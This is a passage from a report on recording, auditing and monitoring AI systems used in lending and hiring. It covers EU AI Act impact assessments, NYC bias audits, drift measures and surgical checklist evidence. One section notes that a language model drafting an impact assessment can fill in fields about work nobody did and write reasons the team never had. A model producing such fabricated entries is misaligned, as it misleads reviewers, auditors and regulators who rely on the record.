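| Decision | Approved, subject to monitoring | Approved by Anne Moss, review chair, on 15 February for loans up to £5,000. A loan officer must read every refusal in this group. |
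| Re-examination | As appropriate | 16 August 2027, or before any use for mortgages |

The second entry contains worse news but is much more useful, because the first gives an outsider nothing to check. An outsider can work out from the second entry's counts that the actual default rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6.5% to 9.5%, so the model overstates the risk by roughly 1.5 to 4.5 points. They can also see that the evidence covers only people the bank approved, and can ask for proof that an officer read the refusals.

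A bank can prove that it set the threshold before the test by giving internal audit a cryptographic hash of the threshold document beforehand. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Corrections to the record should be new, dated entries that leave the old ones readable.

The European Union's 2026 amendments to the AI Act let organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Organisations must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The review file should therefore contain the counts for each group, the code and the team's reasons for needing the data, which will remain after the data is deleted.

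### Five documents and their readers

The record of a review usually draws on several documents, which different people write.

| Document | What it covers | Writer | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset description | Where the data came from, who is missing and who made the labels | The people who collected or prepared the data | Developers and validators |
| Model card | A model's intended uses, test results and limitations, in brief | The developer | Buyers and other developers |
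| Impact assessment | Whom a particular use may harm, and what the organisation will do about it | The deployer | Reviewers, regulators and, if published, the people affected |
| Technical file | How the developer built and tested the system, and how it meets legal requirements | The developer | Regulators and certifiers |
| Decision log | Who approved or refused what, when, why and over whose objections | The review's secretary or chair | Auditors, successors and courts |

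The decision log is the easiest document to neglect, because the other four documents can look complete without it. A bank might have an excellent model card and no record of who accepted the 3-point gap. Log entries should link to the exact version of each document, since a copied test result can go out of date.

### What Article 27 of the AI Act requires

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to set prices and assess risks in life and health insurance. RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the article as amended in 2026.

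A private employer that ranks CVs is therefore usually exempt, even though its software is high-risk. The duty also does not cover critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, or systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Of the systems in this report, the duty most clearly applies to lending models.

The assessment has six required parts. A bank might fill them in like this:

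1. **The process:** online applications for personal loans of up to €5,000.
2. **Period and frequency:** daily for 12 months, on about 3,000 applications a month.
3. **The people affected:** applicants, including recent immigrants and people with short credit histories.
4. **Specific risks of harm:** the model refuses reliable borrowers because their credit records are in another country.
5. **Human oversight:** two named loan officers can overturn a refusal, and they see the original documents.
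6. **Action if harm occurs:** the head of lending suspends automatic refusals, and applicants can complain to a separate team.

For the fourth part, *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "what-if" analysis that moves from general uses to detailed scenarios. The bank might describe one immigrant who applies online and another who applies through a branch. For each, it would ask separately whether the system breaks a legal duty and whether it damages a right.

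The deployer must update the assessment when any of the six parts changes, and send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. In similar cases, the deployer can rely on an earlier assessment or one from the system's provider. That saves work, but a provider in another country knows little about a bank's applicants or its loan officers. A reviewer should insist that the bank write at least the third, fourth and fifth parts itself.

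The official template for the fundamental rights impact assessment is still a draft. The European Commission announced it on 16 November 2026 in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* and invited comments until 15 January 2027. The duty to carry out the assessment applies from 2 December 2027. Deployers will have to use the template once it is final, and the Commission plans an online version.

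Many deployers will already have a data protection impact assessment, and they can copy or cross-reference its relevant parts. *DPIA* (Rijo, 2026) lists some elements that Article 27 lacks. In a data protection assessment, the organisation must consider whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate". If a high risk remains after safeguards, the organisation must consult the regulator before it starts. The regulator has eight weeks to advise, or 14 in complex cases. Article 27 requires only notification. A bank could report a serious risk, describe its complaints procedure and go ahead, so ethics reviewers still have to decide whether it should.

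Neither law sets a scoring method. Mantelero (2026) offers unofficial advice for EU-funded researchers in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*. Rijo (2026) explains in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that the method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numeric scores or averaging across rights. Canada's impact score, by contrast, adds the points together. Rijo (2026) reports in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* that the Catalan data protection authority has released a free desktop tool that also assesses each right separately.

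### Annex IV, ISO/IEC 42005 and the Australian banking questions

Annex IV of the AI Act, *Technical documentation referred to in Article 11(1)* (2024), lists what a developer must put in the technical file for a high-risk system. The list begins with the system's purpose, version and interactions with other software. Later headings cover design choices, training data, tests, performance for particular groups and risk management. The data-protection consultancy DATUREX reproduces the last three headings, which cover the standards applied, the declaration of compliance with the Act, and the plan for monitoring the system after launch. Smaller companies will be able to use a simplified form, which certifiers must accept.

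The technical file describes the system wherever it is used, while the Article 27 assessment describes one organisation's use of it. A bank that builds its own loan model has to write both. The HR-RAI toolkit for hiring software turns the annex into questions, but a developer can answer them all without knowing which people a particular employer will screen.

ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects individuals and society. Any organisation that develops or uses AI can follow it. It covers when to assess a system, who approves the result, foreseeable misuse, and benefits as well as harms. It contains recommendations, not requirements, so a reader can learn little from a claim to "follow ISO/IEC 42005" without seeing the completed assessment.

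The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights Impact Assessment Tool* (2023), developed with National Australia Bank, is the easiest of these documents to use for a loan model. Its 43 questions run from screening to remedies. Some are unusually good at drawing out specific answers, such as those about whether there is a simpler way to achieve the same goal, whether several systems could cumulatively harm the same people, and who owns the risk. Banks should first try to avoid a harm, then reduce it, then remedy whatever remains. A bank that decides a system needs no assessment should record its reasons so that an auditor can examine them.

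| | Who completes it | Subject | Status | Main gap for an ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 27 | Certain deployers | One use of a high-risk system | Compulsory from December 2027 | No decision on whether to go ahead |
| Annex IV | The developer | The system itself | Compulsory for high-risk systems | Little about the local users and people affected |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Developer or deployer | Effects on people and society | Voluntary guidance | No fixed pass mark |
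| Australian banking tool | The bank | A significant decision about a customer | Voluntary, with no protection from liability | No thresholds, and many yes-or-no questions |

None of the four forms requires all nine parts of the entry above. Thresholds and disagreements are the parts most likely to be missing, and a team can add those two fields to any of the forms.

These forms all also work best for systems that stay much the same after launch. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the AI Act assumes a system has clear boundaries and fairly stable risks when someone puts it into use. An AI agent, which plans and takes actions with little supervision, may fit neither assumption. If a bank lets an agent request documents, search for information and email applicants, a description written before launch will soon be inadequate. The record should list every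 tool and permission the agent has, and the bank should log each action that affects an application.

### How good the documents are

The largest body of evidence concerns model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,111 of them. Most models with substantial downloads had a card, but the cards varied widely in how informative they were. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Adding a card was moderately correlated with an increase in weekly downloads, which gives developers some reason to write one but doesn't show that the cards helped anyone choose a suitable model.

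*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 newer cards in more detail. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation measures and computing needs. About 60% mentioned unsuitable uses for the model, and only about 20% discussed interpretability, or how someone could understand the model's outputs. A reviewer of a loan model needs both topics, but developers leave them out far more often than the technical details they probably have to hand.

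These studies mostly show whether a model card mentions a topic, and a card that mentions every topic can still be wrong. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) points out that three earlier studies did not compare model cards with ethics guidelines, so they could not show whether the cards covered what they should. Public model cards are also only indirect evidence of what the confidential files of banks and employers contain.

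Regulators have examined a few of those files. In Spain, FC Barcelona collected biometric data from its roughly 143,000 members while updating its membership records. Its assessment rated 14 of 17 risks as low. The data protection authority found the assessment legally inadequate and fined the club €500,000, according to PPC Land's *Spain fines FC Barcelona €500,000 for failing biometric data protection assessment*. The same authority fined the airport operator Aena €10 million and suspended its biometric boarding system. Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined $11M over biometric boarding program* reports that the authority considered Aena's assessment incomplete and too vague. Aena appealed, calling the penalty disproportionate. These cases show that completing an assessment doesn't protect an organisation if the contents are weak, though two cases can't show how common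 weak assessments are.

### Drafting with a language model

A language model can fill in every field of an impact assessment in minutes, including fields about work nobody did. If asked why the bank chose a 2-point threshold, it can write a sensible reason that no one on the team had. The result may read better than an honest entry, so fluent prose is no longer much evidence that a team thought about a question.

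A language model can help by listing the empty fields, finding places where the model card contradicts the test report, and rewriting a technical summary for applicants. Ordinary code should copy the test results into the record to avoid mistyped figures. The people who made the decision should write the threshold, the disagreement and the reasons themselves.

Someone must also check the draft. If an assessment makes 200 factual claims and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there is an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) that at least one is false. Even if a reviewer traces 30 random claims to their sources and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%, or almost 20 false claims. The reviewer should therefore check every claim the decision depends on, and record who checked it and which model wrote the draft.

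Easy drafting also encourages long documents. *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, which combines the data protection and fundamental rights assessments, is 64 pages long before anyone fills it in. A two-page summary with links to the evidence would make a failed test harder to hide.

### Whether to publish the record

Publishing a review lets outsiders point out things that insiders can miss or prefer not to mention. Allegheny County published both its ethics review and its response, so anyone can see which recommendations the response left out. People subject to the system's decisions also have a reasonable claim to know how the organisation justified it, particularly if they can't go elsewhere.

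Companies object that a full record would reveal trade secrets. That is a fair concern about code and the warning signs a fraud detector looks for, but a table of approval and error rates by group would seldom help a competitor copy a model. According to the Australian tool, commercial confidentiality and competition law may limit what a bank can share, even when it consults people about a system.

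Removing names is not enough to protect privacy. Suppose a bank publishes that it refused 50 people in a small town, but hides the figure for one ethnic group because it is below ten. If the figures for the other groups add up to 47, any reader can work out that the hidden figure is three. To prevent this, the bank would have to hide a second figure or combine the figures for several towns.

The most serious objection is that people write less when they expect strangers or opposing lawyers to read what they write. A candid secret record is more useful to a reviewer than a bland public one. Tom Birch might not put his disagreement in writing if it could appear in a newspaper. Workday has kept its lawyers' bias tests from the people suing it, and other companies may well route their testing through lawyers too.

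Organisations can publish part of a review, for example in a public register that lists each system's purpose, developer, approval date, conditions and contact person. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, public authorities must register their use of most listed high-risk systems in an EU database, with a summary of the Article 27 findings. Private banks have no such duty, so the regulator may be the only outside body that sees their assessments. A developer that considers its listed system exempt from the high-risk rules must also register it. The 2026 amendments shortened the entry for such systems but kept the requirement, on the grounds that registration is "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

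For high-impact decisions, the best default is a public summary with the thresholds, the main results by group, the decision and its conditions. It should explain the substance of any disagreement without naming the person who disagreed. Regulators and auditors should get the full record, and outside researchers could examine the results under a confidentiality agreement. Reviewers can limit the temptation to write less by setting the required fields in advance and refusing approval if any are empty. An organisation that withholds information from the summary should say what kind it is and why, so that others can challenge the reason.

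### Questions for the checklist

1. Could someone who never met the team work out who decided, on what evidence and under what conditions?
2. Did the team date its thresholds before the tests, and can it prove this?
3. Does each entry name the exact version of the model, the data and the documents behind it?
4. Where are the failed tests and the objections?
5. Does Article 27 apply, and which parts of the assessment came from a vendor?
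6. Which text did a language model draft, and who checked it against the evidence?
7. What can the public read, what can only a regulator or auditor read, and who decided to withhold the rest?
8. Who will open the record on the date set for re-examination?

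## Auditing the review and watching the system in use

A complete record shows what the reviewers decided and why, but someone still has to check that it is true. An audit of the system examines its behaviour, for instance by running a bank's loan model on recent applications and counting the errors for each group. An audit of the review examines how the bank approved the model. The auditor reads the file, checks whether the team set its threshold before the test, and looks for proof that staff are meeting the conditions.

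An audit of the review can pass while an audit of the system fails, and vice versa. A bank may have faultless review records for a model that has since changed, and a model that nobody reviewed may still treat applicants well. Suppose a bank approved its model on condition that a loan officer read every refusal. An auditor picks 60 refusals at random, and the access log shows that an officer opened all of them. Up to about 5% of all refusals could still have gone unopened (3 ÷ 60, at 95% confidence), which would be 500 people a year if the bank refuses 10,000.

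Internal auditors work for the organisation but not for the team that built the system. Contracted auditors work for an outside firm that the organisation or its vendor pays. Independent auditors, such as regulators, journalists and academics, choose their own questions and publish without asking the organisation for permission. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, point out that outsiders can often see only a system's outputs, and tend to arrive after launch, when the system may already have harmed people. Internal auditors can question the engineers and stop a project early, but they share the organisation's interests. A high-impact system therefore needs an internal audit before launch and an outside one afterwards.

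### An audit in five stages

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed an internal audit with five stages. The last column below adds one way each stage can fail.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish the purpose, the organisation's stated values and the likely harms | Ethical review of the use, social impact assessment | The scope covers the model but not the staff who act on its score |
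| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview them and start a list of possible failures | Map of the people involved, interview notes | The auditors interview only managers |
| Collecting documents | Check that the expected documents exist | Document checklist, dataset descriptions, model cards | The team writes the documents afterwards to satisfy the audit |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, then rate each failure by likelihood and severity | Test results, risk chart | The auditors test an old version or only easy cases |
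| Reflection | Compare the results with the stated values and agree on repairs | Repair plan, design history, summary report | Nobody has to carry out the plan |

Raji and colleagues apply the stages to two invented projects. The first is a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. Scoping suggests little danger beyond annoyance. During mapping, the auditors realise the booth may not work for some autistic people, or for people from cultures where photographs are formal occasions. The dataset description shows about 78% of the people in the training images are 45 or younger. Tests confirm that the booth works less well for some under-represented groups. The company can train a new version on more varied faces, make the smile trigger optional, and go ahead.

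The second project is a child-abuse screening tool, whose mistakes can do far more harm. After the same five stages, the company might delay or cancel the project. Both cases are hypothetical, so they illustrate the method but don't show that a real company would follow it when a large contract was at stake.

The interviews in the mapping stage matter because two teams' sensible decisions can together cause a problem that neither team's documents would show. For example, one hospital team might lower an alarm threshold to catch more patients while another reduces the number of nurses who answer alarms.

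Raji and colleagues let auditors write missing documents themselves. This keeps an audit moving, but someone else should check those documents. Raji and colleagues also don't specify how close the results for different groups must be, so an auditor can judge a 3-point gap only if the review set a limit. This is another reason to date the limit and keep it on file.

### What an auditor can learn from each level of access

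| Access | What the auditor can establish | What the auditor still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether changing a name, a date or the file format changes the result | How real applicants fare, and whether the tested version is the one in use |
| Outputs and records of real cases | Selection and error rates by group, who is missing, and whether scores predict the outcome | Why a gap arose, and which other models the team rejected |
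| The model, code, training data and staff | Which inputs drive the score, hidden rules, and unfavourable tests that the team left out | How people will use the system next year |

Testing outputs alone is a poor way to find rare faults. Suppose a CV screener has an old rule that rejects anyone with a foreign dialling code, and this affects one application in 1,000. An auditor who submits 500 random test applications has a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of missing the rule, but could find it in an afternoon by reading the code, if given access.

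*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who can see only a system's outputs can't do a rigorous job. Even with full access, an auditor can't read the billions of numbers inside a large language model as they would read a rule, but they can confirm which version is running, read the developer's own test results and see what happens when the team retrains the model without a suspicious input.

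Companies often refuse this access to protect trade secrets. As a compromise, the auditor can work on the company's computers and take away only tables of results. The audit report should always state what the auditor could see, because a finding of no bias is much weaker if the auditor ran 500 test queries than if they examined every decision in a year.

### What New York City's bias audit calculates

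The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City Council passed it in November 2021. After two rounds of public comment and two delays, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) issued final rules in April 2023 and began enforcing the law on 5 July.

An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has audited it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Candidates may ask for an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

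For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each group by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. For a tool that scores people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample instead of the selection rate. That measure can miss a gap at the top of the ranking, where recruiters usually choose.

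The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, subject to other discrimination laws. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, or whether the scores predict good work. Before the rules were final, the Future of Privacy Forum objected in the City of New York's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools Updated* that the law defined the ratio but not what makes an audit adequate. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) finds that the final rules still let auditors decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

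An auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's worked example, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American and Alaska Native women, of whom the tool selected seven out of 17. They make up about 0.7% of applicants, so an auditor could omit that ratio. A sample of 17 is too small to prove anything, but readers should at least know that the group exists.

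### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the study *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports (about 5% of employers) and 13 notices to candidates (about 3%).

Those figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit may not use such software, may use it in a way the law doesn't cover, or may have put the audit on a page the students didn't find. It may also be waiting for an auditor, be unaware of the law, or have decided to keep a bad result private. Outsiders can't tell which explanation applies, a condition the researchers call "null compliance". If 10% of the 391 employers used covered tools, 18 audits would mean nearly half of them complied. If 80% did, about 6% complied.

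Employers have considerable control over whether the law covers them. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weights a screener's score at 40%, and an interview and a skills test at 30% each, needs an audit. It would no longer need one if it changed the weights to 33% for the score, 34% for the interview and 33% for the test. One commenter in the City of New York's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* asked about a score that is 90% structured interview and 10% machine learning. On a plain reading of the final rule, that tool needs no audit, even if the machine learning part decides every close case.

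Employers also have a financial reason to avoid auditing their tools. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day), while a discrimination case based on a published audit could cost much more. Employers who see a poor result may stop using the tool, decide that the law doesn't apply to them, or not publish the audit. Published audits are therefore likely to show better results than audits of all the tools in use would.

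### What the published audits leave out

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) describe 116 audits, in 44 reports, that they had found by November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on these issues, but the team published its data and code so others can check them.

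In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. In an earlier count, 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. The two figures are compatible because each audit reports many ratios, and a single ratio below 0.8 is enough to include the audit in the 53%.

Missing data makes the ratios hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. If *x* people have no recorded group, a group's true selection rate must lie between these limits:

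selected ÷ (applied + *x*) and (selected + *x*) ÷ (applied + *x*)

In the city's example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.84, and another 250 people had an unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them, the selection rate would be 170 ÷ 640 = 26.6% and the ratio 0.51. If it selected them all, the ratio would be about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8 under the first of these extreme assumptions, and 28% if the missing people were divided among groups in the same proportions as everyone else. The 28% figure is more realistic, though people who decline to state their race may well differ from those who do.

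Some audits had little connection with real hiring. About 16% of the reports used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real cases. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so on average the scores would favour no group even if the real tool did.

The rules also let a vendor pool data from many employers, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Suppose two employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. The first selects 60 men and 30 women, and the second selects 30 men and 60 women. Each has an impact ratio of 0.5, but the pooled figures are 90 out of 200 for both sexes, a ratio of 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that the city's example merges data this way and recommends separate ratios for each position.

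Auditors see these problems too. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose company sells software for these audits, list data reliability and the choice of measures among the difficulties they met.

A published audit is weak evidence about a particular employer's hiring. An ethics reviewer should ask the vendor to repeat the calculation with that employer's own applicants, separately for each job and at the cut-off its recruiters use. The vendor should report the number of applicants whose demographic group is unknown beside each impact ratio.

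### The Comptroller's review and the position in 2026

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. It is a good example of auditing a review process because the auditors repeated the agency's work instead of only reading its policies. The DCWP had found one problem when it examined 32 companies' published audits, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

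The DCWP relied mostly on complaints, so the auditors also called the city's 311 helpline with made-up ones. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The DCWP had received very few complaints and had not looked into why.

The DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller had found. It cited limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak, because an agency that waits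 for complaints and loses most of them would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were widespread.

Sources disagree on whether the agency can act without a complaint. *Null Compliance* says the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller considers proactive enforcement permissible. The Comptroller's reading seems better because the law does not require a complaint before a case can go to court, and the commissioner can issue subpoenas, as WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) notes.

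Enforcement may now become stricter. The DCWP has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale reports that the agency has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and the firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that in October Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. It is not yet clear how much of this effort will go into hiring software.

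The audit has not become more demanding. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but does not change the bias audit. The city defines its racial and sex categories by reference to the EEO-1 report, which the federal EEOC has proposed to end. If the report ends, the city may have to write its own definitions.

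### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

New York's rule disqualifies an auditor who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or who has a job with or a financial stake in the employer or vendor. These conditions are sensible, but they still let the vendor choose the auditor, supply the data and pay for the audit. An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that gave tools a "pass" even when most applicants' demographic group was unknown, and found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

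The best way to protect an auditor's independence is for someone other than the audited organisation to choose and pay the auditor. A regulator could assign auditors from a list and charge the companies a fee. Without such a system, an organisation's board, rather than its product team, can appoint the auditor for a fixed term of several years that the organisation can't end because of a bad result. The auditor should disclose how much of its income comes from that organisation.

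The auditor also needs some control over the scope of the audit. If a bank asks only whether its model treats men and women alike, the auditor can answer correctly and still miss a serious problem with age. The contract should let the auditor add questions, and the report should list any that the client refused.

Under Local Law 144, the employer publishes the audit summary. Gerchick and colleagues saw new audits replace old ones at the same web address, which made it difficult to compare years. They recommend a public archive run by the enforcing agency. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but impact ratios cannot establish that. An auditor should therefore have the right to publish a correction if a client misdescribes the findings.

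Almost anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. New York requires auditors to be "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" but doesn't require training or a licence. A competent team needs a statistician, someone who can examine the software, and someone who knows the work, such as a recruiter or a nurse. Reviewers can ask to see an earlier report in which the auditor found something wrong.

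### ISO certificates and the EU's conformity assessment

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessment, internal audits and correcting faults. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard, usually for three years with yearly checks. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for those certification bodies, including what their auditors must know. This partly settles what qualifications auditors need, but only for audits of management systems.

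A certificate shows that the organisation has a process for finding and fixing problems, not that any particular model is accurate or fair. A bank could be certified even if its loan model had a 20-point gap in approvals, as long as it had assessed the gap and followed its own procedure for accepting it. A buyer should check that the certificate covers the relevant product and office, and still ask for test results.

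The EU's AI Act requires the provider of each high-risk system to complete a conformity assessment before selling or using it. The assessment establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data, documentation, oversight and accuracy. For hiring and credit systems, the Act as adopted in 2024 lets the provider do this itself. The provider checks its own quality management and technical file, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, so the mark on a CV screener usually means that the provider believes the system complies. An outside certifier, called a notified body, takes part for some biometric systems and for many products that already need one, such as higher-risk medical devices.

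Self-assessment would be easier to check against detailed standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, a European standard that the Commission has accepted for this purpose, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. But only one such standard had appeared by October 2026, so for most requirements providers must still decide what counts as accurate enough or as adequate data, and explain their choice in the file. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't fill that gap, because it concerns how an organisation manages AI, not whether a particular system meets the Act.

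### Complaints, incidents and outcome gaps

An audit describes a system at one point in time, so between audits the organisation should watch for complaints, incidents, gaps between groups and drift, a gradual change in the data or in how well the model works.

New York's experience shows why a low number of complaints is not reassuring. If only a quarter of complaints get through, four on file could mean that people tried to complain 16 times. An organisation should send its own test complaints every few months, through each channel applicants use, and time the response.

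An incident is an event in which the system harmed or could have harmed someone. An entry in the incident log should give the date, the system version, what happened, the cause, how many people it affected and what the organisation did for them. The log should include near misses because the same fault may cause harm later. For example, if a warning system mixes up two patients, one nurse may notice in time to prevent harm, but another may not.

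Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a hiring system that unlawfully rejects older applicants could qualify.

To check for outcome gaps, the team recalculates the measures it chose for the approval, using new cases and the same limits. Some outcomes take a long time to appear. A lender that predicts default within two years, for example, might track missed payments in the first three months as an early sign and check later whether they predicted the defaults.

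### Measuring drift

Lenders commonly measure drift with the population stability index (PSI). The analyst sorts scores into bands and compares the share of people in each band now with the share when the bank approved the model:

PSI = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose half of applicants used to score in the low-risk band and half in the high-risk band, and the shares are now 60% and 40%.

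- Low-risk band: (0.6 − 0.5) × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.5) = 0.1 × 0.182 = 0.018
- High-risk band: (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.5) = −0.1 × −0.223 = 0.022

The total is about 0.04. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 needs no action, and one above 0.25 indicates a large change.

That rule can miss a lot of harm. If the shift goes the other way, so that 60% of applicants land in the high-risk band, the index is still only 0.04. Yet if the bank refuses everyone in that band, it now turns down 1,000 more of every 10,000 applicants.

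The population stability index (PSI) can be zero while a model becomes much less fair. A lender might have 500 applicants from each of two groups and approve those in the low-risk band, which contains 250 people from each group. After an update, the band contains 350 people from the first group and 150 from the second. It still holds half of all applicants, so the PSI is 0, but the second group's approval rate has fallen from 50% to 30% and the impact ratio from 1 to 0.43. The PSI also stays at zero if the distribution of scores doesn't change but people in the low-risk band default twice as often.

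Small samples cause the opposite error. With ten bands and 100 applicants in each period, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18. The team should therefore treat the index as one warning among several, calculate it separately for each group that is large enough, and always check outcomes too.

### Events that reopen a review

Monitoring protects people only if someone has to act on the results, so the approval should list the events that reopen the review and the first step to take after each.

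| Event | First step | What the reviewers examine again |
|---|---|---|
| The team or vendor changes the model, an important input or the cut-off | Rerun the fixed test cases before release | Every claim that depends on the changed part |
| Someone wants to use the system for a new purpose or group | Wait for approval | The whole case, starting with the purpose |
| A gap or error rate passes its agreed limit | Suspend automatic refusals | The cause, and possible alternatives |
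| A serious incident occurs, or several people make the same complaint | Stop the affected function and look for others with the same problem | The safeguard that failed |
| An auditor finds that staff are not meeting a condition | Set a short deadline, after which the approval lapses | Whether the condition was realistic |
| The law changes or the approval expires | Get legal advice, or stop if no one has renewed the approval | The duties that changed, and all results since launch |

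Complaints staff, auditors and the people who use the system every day often see a problem before the product team does. Each of them should also be able to reopen a review by reporting the problem directly to the reviewers.

Some triggers for reopening the review depend on how large a change is. If every minor software patch reopened the full review, staff would soon stop reporting patches. But a developer who decides alone what counts as minor has an incentive to understate the change, just as a team that scores its own risk has an incentive to score it low. A reasonable compromise is to rerun the fixed test cases after every change and reopen the review if more than an agreed share of decisions differ, such as four of 200.

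### Questions for the checklist

1. Did the auditor examine the system, the review that approved it, or both?
2. Could the auditor see only outputs, real cases as well, or everything?
3. Who chose and paid the auditor, and which questions did the client refuse?
4. Has this auditor ever reported a failure, and may it publish or correct its findings?
5. If there is a bias audit, how much of the data comes from this organisation, and how many people have no recorded group?
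6. What does each certificate or CE mark cover, and did anyone outside the company check it?
7. Do test complaints reach the right person, and how quickly?
8. Which harmful changes would the drift measure miss, and what else would detect them?
9. Which events reopen the review, and who besides the product team can report one?

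## Whether checklists change what organisations do

An auditor can confirm that a team completed every item on its checklist, but this helps a loan applicant or a patient only if completing the items changed the system or stopped it. Almost nobody has measured whether ethics checklists have this effect. Researchers have measured the effect of checklists in surgery, where they can count deaths.

### Surgical checklists and deaths

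The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The team goes through them aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. They confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, count the sponges and needles, and introduce themselves by name and role. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) compared patients at eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to New Delhi, before and after the hospitals began using the checklist.

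Whole health systems later adopted surgical checklists. Ontario's health ministry made hospitals report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards. Scotland introduced the checklist between 2008 and 2010, and *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland* (Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues) examined hospital records from 2000 to 2014. The Scottish death rates below come from healthandcare.scot's *Deaths after surgery fall across Scotland* (2019).

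| | Cases | Deaths at the start | Deaths at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | 3,733 patients before and 3,955 after | 1.5% | 0.8% |
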